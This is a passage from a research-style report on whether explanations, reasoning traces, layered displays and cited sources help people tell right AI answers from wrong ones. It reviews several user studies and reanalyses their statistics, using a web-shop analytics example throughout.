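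### More agreement is not always better judgement

In a study of tutoring, written reasons had two effects that nearly cancelled out. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. The results are averages across both groups.

| | AI's label only | Label and written reasoning |
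|---|---|---|
| Went wrong when the AI was wrong | 71% | 77% |
| Went wrong when the AI was right | 17% | 14% |
| Correct overall | 72% | 74% |

Across all the displays tested, written reasoning significantly increased overreliance and reduced the rejection of correct suggestions. It had no significant effect on accuracy, and it raised the average time per judgement from about 6 seconds to about 11. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's message had no significant effect on either kind of error. Following the AI every time would have given 80% accuracy, higher than either group achieved with any display.

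*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve meaningfully. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw only its prediction.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which is an increase in accuracy of only about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the odds runs from no change to a 33% increase.

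The improvement came mainly from people accepting correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily produce. So the study did not show that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors. It can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, because each person saw only about four pieces of wrong advice.

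The same experiment tested another way to show more of the AI's working. The AI had judged each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone and from both together. Showing the separate verdicts led people to accept more of the right advice but override less of the wrong advice (35.8%, compared with 41.9% when the verdicts were not shown). The effect appeared when the separate verdicts agreed, where showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%.

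The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its separate verdicts agreed or not. Agreement therefore didn't make the AI more likely to be right, but people treated it as confirmation. A trace that reaches the same conclusion by three routes could mislead readers in the same way, since all three come from one model and may share the same mistake.

### Explanations that helped people find errors

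Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, more than the AI itself.

With these explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw no explanation. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without them. People who saw explanations written by human experts did less well, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

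This result is hard to reconcile with that of Fernandes and colleagues, who also used LSAT-style questions and GPT-5 but found no benefit from summaries. Their answer-only group scored higher, at about 62%, which left less room to improve. The texts also differed, since a summary of a trace describes the model's reasoning, while an explanation written for the reader can give the argument for an answer more directly. Chance may also have contributed, because Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people per display. They also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests that one of them is a reporting mistake.

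The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which participants had to pick the missing panel of a pattern. No explanation improved accuracy beyond what the AI's bare answer achieved. In a separate test with 27 people, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. An explanation is easier to use as a check on an LSAT question because a reader can compare each step with the words of the passage. A paragraph about shapes is harder to compare with a picture. Similarly, written directions didn't help people check a route through a maze.

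Length may matter as well, although the evidence is thin. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge AI answers of 42 to 150 words. When the AI was wrong, people judged about 54% of medium-length answers correctly, compared with 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. But the study had only seven wrong answers, and their lengths varied from question to question, so the medium-length group may just have contained the easier errors. The wrong answers also had sound reasoning followed by a wrong conclusion, so the result may not apply when the reasoning itself is faulty.

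### Choosing the amount

Suppose a longer display raises the share of right outputs that readers accept by ΔH and the share of wrong outputs they accept by ΔF. If p is the share of outputs that are right, B the benefit of accepting a right one and L the loss from accepting a wrong one, the extra text is worth showing when

p · ΔH · B > (1 − p) · ΔF · L

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, adding the explanation is worthwhile only when the system is right more than 57% of the time. If the harm is three times the good, the threshold rises to 80%. These thresholds assume that readers would behave the same way with a more accurate system, which they might not, and they leave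 out reading time.

A short summary is a reasonable default when the system is right more often than the reader and she has no extra information. It will probably lead her to accept more of the system's conclusions, and most of them will be right. Mishra and colleagues point out that accepting more of them would lower accuracy if the reader were right more often than the system.

Job titles are a poor guide to who is more reliable. In the tutoring study, trained tutors rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions than other people did, but they were no more accurate without the AI (69.6% against 71.4%). A team should test some intended readers on questions with known answers and compare their unaided scores with the system's.

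A bare answer is safer when the reader has important information that the system lacks. The display should state what the system did not use, and the reader should record her own view before she sees the answer. The hiring experiment suggests that she should also write down her reasons, so she can see them when she reads the recommendation, but nobody has shown that this works. If she also needs the system's reasons, they should include whatever counts against its conclusion.

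When a reader can't check an answer's reasoning, a summary or the full reasoning may persuade her without helping her reject wrong answers. If errors are also common or serious, she needs something outside the text, such as a source or a colleague who can rerun the analysis. Until she has it, the display should mark the answer as unchecked.

When a reader can check the answer, the display should contain what she needs to check it. For a logical argument, that may be a written explanation with every step. For a count, she needs the filter and the records, and a paragraph about the model's reasoning adds little. The full trace is most useful to someone investigating how the system worked, such as an analyst who wants to know whether the model tried another filter and dropped it. Even then, the trace only provides leads to follow up, because it may not accurately show how the model reached its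 answer.

Readers' preferences aren't enough to decide which format to use. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), participants preferred reasoning that the model had organised into plans or subproblems, but plain step-by-step text was better for finding errors.

For the web shop, these conditions call for a different amount of detail at each link in the chain. The manager needs the 31.30% figure with its counts and filter, but not an account of how the chatbot arrived at them. For the delivery charge, she needs only a short summary of the rival causes. Before she reads it, the display should prompt her to list what else happened in South Africa that month, because the courier strike isn't in the log. The trace can go to the analyst who reruns the count.

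## Putting the conclusion first and the evidence on demand

The web shop's manager and its analyst need different parts of the same explanation. A layered explanation can serve both on one screen by showing the conclusion first and the reasons, calculation and records on request.

Interface designers call this technique progressive disclosure. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, trace it to the Xerox Star, an office computer from 1981, and to early word processors. Those programs hid advanced commands so beginners would make fewer mistakes and learn faster.

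Hiding evidence is riskier than hiding a command. A beginner can write a good letter without ever finding the mail-merge menu, but a manager who doesn't open the evidence may pay for a redesign the shop didn't need.

### The mood meter behind the idea

Springer and Whittaker arrived at their proposal through two studies of the E-meter, a program that rates how positive a piece of writing is on a scale from 0 to 100. A user types at least 100 words about an emotional experience, and the program adds up weights for the individual words. Its rating is off by about 16 points on average. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by its weight.

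In the first study, 74 people used both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred it and half preferred the gauge alone, and their trust in the two didn't differ. Thirteen said the colours were distracting, although workload ratings were the same for both versions.

Some other reasons for preferring the gauge are more worrying. About a quarter of the people who chose it believed that it took the whole passage into account, although both versions added up the same word weights. The gauge also concealed mistakes. One participant turned against the coloured version because it marked "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant. The gauge used the same weight without showing it to the user.

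In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students. Half saw the colours while typing, and half saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". Several students wanted to see only the most important words. Four thought the colours contradicted the gauge, for example because most of the coloured words were green but the overall rating was slightly negative. They had assumed that the program compared the number of positive and negative words, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones, and the display did not show how the words were combined into a rating.

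One student pressed the button, read the coloured words and wanted to press it again: "I want bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does." This led Springer and Whittaker to suggest explaining the system in layers. The first press would open a one-sentence explanation, the second would show the most influential words, and later presses would show the remaining words and then details of the data and the model.

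They didn't test this series, since the button in their study opened only one layer. Neither study measured whether people could tell a good rating from a bad one. The work is a reason to try layers, but to do so carefully, because a simple top layer can make a system seem cleverer than it is.

### The web shop in four layers

The web shop's finding could look like this. The counts again assume 2,000 sessions a month, and the cart comparison is the invented one.

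| Layer | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Conclusion (always visible) | "On mobile in South Africa, 626 of the 1,346 sessions with an item in the cart (46.5%) didn't reach checkout. We don't know why, or what a change would gain. The log may be missing some checkouts." |
| Reasons | The same percentage for other countries and for the other steps. Possible causes and their status: delivery charge, not supported by a comparison of 1,200 carts; slow pages and rejected cards, not tested |
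| Calculation | Each filter in plain words, with the number of sessions before and after it and the values it dropped; then 1,346 − 720 = 626 |
| Records | Examples of sessions that the filters kept and dropped, the full log, the code and the reasoning trace |

The conclusion gives the loss as a share of carts, the likelier reading of the chatbot's 31.30%, and avoids the loaded word "abandoned".

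The layers can open in any order. Selecting "46.5%" should open the calculation directly, and selecting "We don't know why" should open the list of causes. An analyst who only wants to check the count shouldn't have to click through a discussion of delivery charges.

Each layer should also show how it leads to the one above. If the calculation layer gives the loss as 31.3% of all sessions, with no comment, a manager who has just read 46.5% may think one of the figures is wrong, much as the students thought the coloured words contradicted the gauge. A short label such as "the same 626 sessions, as a share of all 2,000" would prevent this.

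### What should never be in a lower layer

A simple test is to imagine that the manager reads the top layer and closes the page. If something further down would have changed her decision, it belongs at the top. For most findings, that includes:

- the count and the group behind every percentage
- whether anyone has tested the claimed cause
- any check that failed, such as payments with no matching checkout event
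- any important information the system didn't have, such as news of a courier strike
- the range of a predicted gain, or both estimates if they rest on different assumptions

There isn't room for every caveat, so the designer has to choose. One way is to compare their expected costs, multiplying the chance that each doubt is justified by the cost of ignoring it. If there is a 10% chance that missing checkout events explain the loss, and the shop would then waste $2,000 on a redesign, the expected cost of ignoring that doubt is $200. A 30% chance that the filter left out some tablets may have no expected cost, if including them would move the figure by a point without changing the decision. That caveat can go in the calculation layer.

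Springer and Whittaker, by contrast, suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback at first, even if it hides possible system errors, because it helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. That is reasonable for a mood meter, where a wrong rating does little harm and the user already knows how she felt. The manager has no such knowledge to check the conclusion against, so she needs to see known errors immediately.

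### How often people open the evidence

How much a designer can safely leave to the lower layers depends on how many readers open them, and few users of ordinary chatbots do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports user tests of several chatbots that cite references. On every platform, people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

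*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. In the study, 208 people reviewed eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict and its stated certainty. The AI was right about half of them. Participants could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes on the same screen. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some people also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

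Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
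| Discrimination | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |

People who saw an explanation opened less of the evidence, but they were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised the documents, so readers may have needed the originals less. An explanation that left out an inconvenient document could have had a very different effect. A cautious person could also choose "do more research" whenever she felt unsure, so declining to use a verdict doesn't necessarily show that she recognised an error.

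Several features of the study probably encouraged people to look at the documents. They opened in the same window, whereas many chatbots send readers to another website, and the explanations referred to them by number. Participants had also agreed to spend half an hour checking claims, which is not how most people use a chatbot. For comparison, Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people clicked on sources 22–28% of the time for factual questions and about 7% for health questions.

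They also found that people who trusted the AI more used the evidence less (r = −0.29). The correlation is modest and doesn't show which causes which, but it suggests that when evidence is shown only on demand, the readers most likely to accept a wrong conclusion may be the least likely to open the evidence that would correct it.

The form of the link matters too. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people used a chatbot to research a short essay on a policy question. The chatbot showed its sources in a collapsed list, in cards that appeared on hovering, in a list below each answer, or in a sidebar that stayed visible. Participants had to cite at least four sources, which gave them a reason to look.

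Even so, people clicked through to a source less than once per exchange with the chatbot. The group with the collapsed list spent the most time reading opened sources, an average of 69 seconds in a session that typically lasted 23 minutes. The group with hover cards spent 23 seconds, but the cards already showed an extract, so that figure leaves out some of their reading. Trust did not differ significantly between the four designs.

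The sidebar worked better when there were many sources. An automated scorer rated the critical thinking in each essay, and He and Liu modelled how the scores changed with the number of citations in the chatbot's answers. Compared with the collapsed list, the sidebar started 0.36 points lower and gained 0.02 points per citation, so the two would break even at

0.36 / 0.02 = 18 citations

The published coefficients are rounded, so the true figure could easily be 14 or 24. The chatbot averaged about 26 citations per session. The number of citations was not randomly assigned, and essay quality is a poor proxy for catching wrong claims, but the result suggests that hiding everything by default isn't always best. A sidebar is clutter for a finding with two sources, but with 30 it saves the reader from having to remember which ones she has already opened.

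### What makes a reader look further

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) watched how 24 people moved between a causal graph and two kinds of text. The graph showed which factors affected which and let participants change a value and see what happened. One text stated the relationships directly, and the other told them as a story. The six tasks involved rice farming, education and supply chains.

Everyone used the graph or its numbers to work out the basic structure, although some read a text first. Twenty of the 24 participants said they switched when they became unsure about something specific. One, for example, went to the direct explanation to find out whether an arrow meant an increase or a decrease. People turned to the story mainly to understand unfamiliar topics, such as why a larger leaf area makes rice plants more likely to fall over.

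This suggests labelling each link with the question it answers, since a manager learns more from "Which sessions did you count?" than from "Show details". It also suggests keeping the text short, because 22 people complained about length, repetition or technical terms.

People looked further when they already felt unsure, but a wrong conclusion stated clearly may not make anyone feel unsure. Deng and colleagues' graphs and texts had all passed the researchers' checks, so the study can't show whether people would have looked for an error they had no reason to suspect.

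Asked about the ideal explanation, 21 of the 24 interviewees wanted layers, details on demand or a display that adapted to them. But what people say they want can differ from what they do. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), a study of a tool that shows a model's reasoning as an editable tree, most participants said they would want to double-check the reasoning if they were asking for advice for themselves, but one said that reading it every time might not be practical. The low click rates in ordinary chatbots suggest that this participant was right.

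Deng and colleagues also compared the two texts in an experiment with 240 people. Story readers answered 91.5% of the causal questions correctly, and direct-text readers 87.9%. The main analysis couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction, but a secondary analysis found a small benefit (p = .042). Seven of the 24 interviewees found the story's details distracting, so the story probably belongs in an optional layer.

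### Layers that climb from records to motives

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, built a hierarchy that runs from raw records to a broad conclusion. Their system, Tempo, takes screenshots of a person's computer and tries to work out the person's long-term goals. It has four levels:

1. **Operations** describe what happened on the screen, such as searching for "Gareth Bale retirement".
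2. **Actions** group operations that share a purpose. Tempo combined that search with a message to a friend about football and a visit to the player's Wikipedia page, and described them as following up on the conversation.
3. **Activities** are recurring patterns of actions, such as managing homesickness through music, food and family messages.
4. **Strivings** are long-term goals, such as preserving cultural identity and family connections while living abroad.

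Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. They rated the accuracy of the strivings 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, and rated the editing experience significantly higher when they could work with the hierarchy. So people can find a layered trace useful, at least for correcting a system's description of them.

They were unusually well placed to do so because they knew their own goals and could reject a wrong striving without opening a screenshot. The product manager does not know why South African shoppers leave.

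Tempo also shows where a hierarchy can go wrong. The lowest level describes what happened without explaining why, and each level above it adds some interpretation. By the time the system has inferred a life goal from a Google search, several other goals would fit the same screenshots equally well. An evidence chain has the same problem between observation and mechanism, so a link from a sentence about the delivery charge to the 626 sessions should mark which part of the sentence the records support.

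### The missing comparison with a bare output

A brief search found no randomized comparison between a layered display and a bare output, which is the main gap in the case for layers.

Some experiments come close. Law and colleagues randomly assigned people to see data claims with citations, with code or with no explanation, but measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not what they decided. Warren and colleagues let everyone open the evidence, and He and Liu gave everyone sources. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, cite a 2025 study of layered explanations in clinical diagnosis by Muralidhar, Belloum and Ashok. They say it showed less overload and more appropriate reliance, but don't mention a comparison with a bare output.

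The gap matters because a row of sources under an answer may make the answer look well supported, even to readers who never open them. Warren and colleagues suggest this may have happened in the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which sources improved people's judgements although most people didn't click on any.

Until someone runs such a trial, it is safer to design the top layer for readers who won't check the evidence, and to treat the lower layers as a convenience for those who want to.

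### Plain steps, plans and graphs

The reasons layer also needs a structure, which can be plain steps, a plan followed by a solution, or a graph. Two recent experiments appear to give conflicting results about which is best.

Zhou and colleagues tested 125 undergraduates on solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. One was static plain text. The other three were interactive and presented the same reasoning as text, pseudo-code (a simplified programming notation) or a graph with a node for each quantity. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

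| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive pseudo-code | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They didn't differ significantly from one another on overall judgements, so the study doesn't show that a graph is better than interactive text. The differences in time between pairs of formats weren't significant either. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake.

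The interactive formats had buttons, but they also kept the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. Any of these features could have helped, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The mix of solutions is a bigger problem. Every student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. If e is the share of wrong solutions a student flags and f the share of right solutions she flags, her expected score is

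0.9 · e + 0.1 · (1 − f)

Suppose students with plain text flag 72% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones, which gives them a score of about 74%, and students with the graph flag 90% of wrong solutions and 50% of right ones, which gives them 86%. Those scores are close to the real ones, but discrimination, the difference between the two flag rates, would have fallen from 62 points to 40.

The students were probably finding real mistakes rather than flagging steps blindly. The solutions had four to seven steps, so blind flagging would pick the right step only about one time in five, and students with the graph located 85.2% of the errors. But the study provides little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution, for a total of about 31 per format.

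Lim and colleagues measured false alarms directly. Fifty participants each looked at a problem in six formats, some with a planted error and some without. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents, and GPT-5 wrote all the solutions.

| Format | Errors located | False alarms | Chosen as overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
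| Most common answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps had the best results on both measures, but the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 21 of 22 errors located and 2 false alarms in 26 correct solutions. The 19.2% false-alarm rate for plans is consistent with 5 in 26, a difference of only three responses, which could easily be chance. The difference in locating errors is larger and less likely to be chance.

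The preference for plans is also slight, at 13 people against 11 for plain steps. People's impressions were partly right. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 chose plain steps, the most common answer. But they favoured subproblems, the format with the most false alarms, for pinpointing an error.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies is what they changed. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in four ways. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the solutions differed in wording, length and detail as well as structure. Plans might have done badly because they are hard to check, or because GPT-5 wrote more when asked for one.

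The studies also compared "plain steps" with different alternatives. Zhou and colleagues' study compared them with interactive displays that had colours and summaries, while nothing in Lim and colleagues' study was interactive. Plain steps could well be better than a static plan but worse than the same steps with good navigation.

The study designs also affect the scores. Lim and colleagues' participants saw the same problem six times, and every correct version reached the same answer. By the third or fourth version, they had probably learned what a correct solution looked like, which would make errors much easier to find. Random ordering keeps this familiarity from favouring one format, but familiarity may help explain why participants located 95.5% of errors in plain steps, compared with 66.1% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The tasks differed as well, and errors in the factual problems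 appeared only in the subproblem and template formats, which makes those two harder to compare with the rest.

Together, the studies support keeping the reasoning in short, ordered steps and making those steps easier to navigate. For the web shop, the reasons layer could keep the manager's question in view, use one colour for "sessions with an item in the cart" throughout, and link each step to its count. There is little reason to add a plan at the top just to look organised.

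Showing only the "key steps" is also risky because a designer who picks three will probably leave out one that some readers consider essential. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, and the participants agreed only weakly in every format (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement). The full list should therefore be one click away.

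Readers can also follow the structure of an argument without knowing whether it is right. In the study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that displays reasoning traces as interactive visualisations, participants had to summarise the model's strategy, find the step where it became confident and estimate how much of the trace consisted of checking. They judged the correctness of the final answer separately, so a reader could do well on all the other questions and still accept a wrong answer.

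Errors in data analysis can be harder to find than errors in the maths problems, because the information needed to find them may not be on the screen. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study had all the information they needed, because the screen showed the problem next to the solution. In the web shop example, readers can't detect a silent filter, however the steps are arranged, unless the dropped values appear beside the step that removed them.

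## Judging whether readers can tell sound reasoning from plausible reasoning

A reader who opens every layer of a display still has to decide whether the reasoning holds. She can't check much of an evidence chain by recalculating it, as she could with Zhou and colleagues' maths problems. The manager can redo the subtraction behind the 626 lost sessions, but when she first reads that the delivery charge puts shoppers off, she can only judge whether the claim is convincing.

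### Planted flaws in moral judgements

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested readers on reasoning they couldn't recalculate or look up. Each of 800 people saw an image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

The researchers started with reasoning that had passed a check for errors and added one of three flaws to most of it. They created omissions by deleting a sentence that the verdict depended on and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They created contradictions by reversing the meaning of such a sentence, and invented details by adding something plausible that neither the image nor the text contained. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their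 trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 39.4% figure overstates how well people noticed missing steps, because 15.5% reported an error even when the reasoning was clean. Subtracting this false-alarm rate leaves 24 percentage points for missing steps, 54 for contradictions and 51 for invented details.

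People were more likely to report an error when they disliked the verdict, whether or not the researchers had planted one. Half the verdicts disagreed with the label in the researchers' dataset, which reflects what most annotators thought. Among chains with no planted flaw, people reported an error in 4% of those whose verdict matched the label and 27% of those whose verdict didn't. Some of the 27% may be reasonable objections, since a reader who rejects a moral conclusion will probably also reject one of the principles behind it. Reports of planted flaws also rose when the verdict didn't match, from 31% to 48% for missing steps and from 55% to 82% for contradictions.

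Agreement and trust were closely correlated (r = 0.82), while people who reported an error tended to agree less (r = −0.29) and trust less (r = −0.45). The design probably inflates the first correlation, because participants gave the two ratings one after the other and half the verdicts were ones most people would reject. The averages are easier to interpret. When the reasoning had no contradiction, trust averaged 4.45 for correct verdicts and 1.97 for incorrect ones. When the verdict was correct but the reasoning contained a contradiction, it averaged 3.10. Trust therefore fell by 2.48 points when the verdict was unpopular, but by only 1.35 when the reasoning contained a contradiction.

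That is partly reasonable, since a wrong verdict is good evidence that a system will make more mistakes. But the manager doesn't know the right answer when she reads an analysis. Her agreement means only that the conclusion matches what she already believed, which is much weaker evidence about the system's reliability.

People who missed a planted flaw rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost the same as people who saw clean reasoning. Those who spotted a flaw rated their agreement at 3.30 and their trust at 1.99. This suggests that noticing a flaw usually lowers trust, and that the difficulty lies in noticing it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that agreement makes people less attentive, because they didn't assign participants to notice or miss the flaw.

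The rate in ordinary use may be lower, because the question about errors came first, which alerted participants that there might be some to find.

### Confident wording

The researchers also randomly varied how confident the wording sounded. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed.

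Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. Part of the drop in error reports may be harmless, though, because the figures for tone almost certainly include clean chains, where fewer reports would be an improvement. In the main results, error reports average 58% across the three kinds of flawed reasoning and 48% when clean chains are included, and the figures for tone are close to 48%. The drop was largest for missing steps, so a decline in false alarms is unlikely to explain all of it.

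The wording in an evidence chain should be only as confident as the evidence allows. If nobody has tested the delivery charge as a cause, the sentence about it shouldn't include "clearly". A summary also needs to keep the hedges from the longer text, because they are easy to cut for length and may prompt a reader to look again.

### Why a missing step is hard to see

Consider this version of the web shop's chain:

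1. **Observation:** on mobile in South Africa, 46.5% of sessions with an item in the cart don't reach checkout.
2. **Data:** 1,346 sessions put an item in the cart, and 720 reached checkout.
3. **Mechanism:** shoppers first see the delivery charge on the cart page, and it puts them off.
4. **Impact:** showing the charge on the product page would bring some of these shoppers to checkout.

Even if the first three lines are true, the fourth may be false. It depends on the unstated premise that shoppers who dislike the charge on the cart page would accept it if they saw it sooner. If they object to the price itself, they will leave from the product page instead. The shop would then record fewer abandoned carts, which looks like success, without making any more sales.

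The missing premise is harder for the manager to catch than a contradiction or an invented detail would be. If another line said that delivery to South Africa was free, she could compare the two lines. If the analysis cited a customer survey that never took place, she could ask to see it. To catch the missing premise, she has to think of a sentence that isn't on the screen and then doubt it. If she already believes it, she will probably assume it without noticing.

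Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Most are harmless because people leave out what their listeners already know, and a chain that stated everything would be unreadable. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found some of the deleted steps too obvious to mention. The 39.4% may therefore understate how often people notice an omission that matters.

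Language models have the same difficulty. Park and colleagues asked six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether the reasoning contained an error. The models caught 30% to 68% of missing steps, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. Asking repeatedly didn't help much. In a test with five attempts per item, the checker found every contradiction on every attempt, but it found only 42% of the missing steps at least once.

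The wording of the request made a much larger difference:

| Request | Missing steps flagged | Clean chains flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 11 points |
| Say which of three defined flaws is present, if any | 79% | 20% | 59 points |
| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

Telling the checker what counts as an omission more than doubled the share of omissions it caught, without adding false alarms. When pressed to look for omissions, it caught a few more but also objected to half of the sound reasoning. No one has tested whether definitions help people in the same way. They are easy to try, for example by giving each link in the chain a line labelled "This follows only if…". A blank after that label should be easier to notice than a sentence missing from a paragraph.

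Park and colleagues also argue that omissions are the most common flaw in the reasoning that models ordinarily produce, though the evidence for this is weaker. Their automated judge flagged some flaw in 23% of GPT-5.2's chains. Given the same kind of request, it also flagged 20% of the chains that people had checked and found clean, so many of the omissions it counted may not be real.

### Exam problems that readers could hardly solve

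Participants in the moral study could rely on their own views. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* largely removed that option by using problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers recruited 125 high-school graduates who knew enough maths, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems themselves.

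Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Twenty-five people were assigned to each of five displays. One display showed only the answer, and the other four each added one thing to it, either the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification written afterwards, or a pair of arguments for and against the answer. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

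| Shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures don't support this. A display that merely persuades would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The two-sided arguments improved discrimination by almost the same amount, raising acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and lowering acceptance of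 wrong ones by 7.3. The summary also improved both rates, but by less. The one-sided justification comes closest to the paper's description, but it still raised acceptance of right answers much more (13.6 points) than acceptance of wrong ones (3.8).

The paper's main measure points the same way. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and with H and F for the shares of each that people accept,

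false trust = F / (H + F)

False trust was 47.3% for the answer alone, 43.9% with the justification, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided arguments. The paper states that traces and justifications increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in its table every kind of explanation reduced it. The paper attributes the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge. Random assignment should have made that knowledge roughly equal in all five groups, so the difference would still be evidence that the explanations reduced false trust.

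### How much 25 people per display can settle

None of these rankings is secure. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so the usual 95% margin for discrimination is

1.96 × √[H(1 − H)/100 + F(1 − F)/100]

which comes to about 13 or 14 points for every display. For the difference between two displays, it is about 19 points. The trace's advantage over the bare answer is therefore 14.8 ± 19 points, which is consistent with anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. The advantage of the two-sided arguments is 14.6 ± 19. The difference between the trace and the two-sided arguments is 0.2 ± 19, so the study can't say which is better.

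The clearest results are for right answers, where the trace and the justification each raised acceptance by about 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. But these are the two largest of eight comparisons, and chance alone will sometimes produce one or two this clear. The margin is also calculated as if the judgements were independent, although each person made eight and everyone's eight included the same four problems. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, and some of its percentages differ by a point or so between tables.

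If the rates are roughly right, readers of the two-sided arguments would accept about seven fewer right answers and seven fewer wrong ones, out of 100 of each, than readers of the trace. The two-sided arguments would therefore be the better choice whenever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good.

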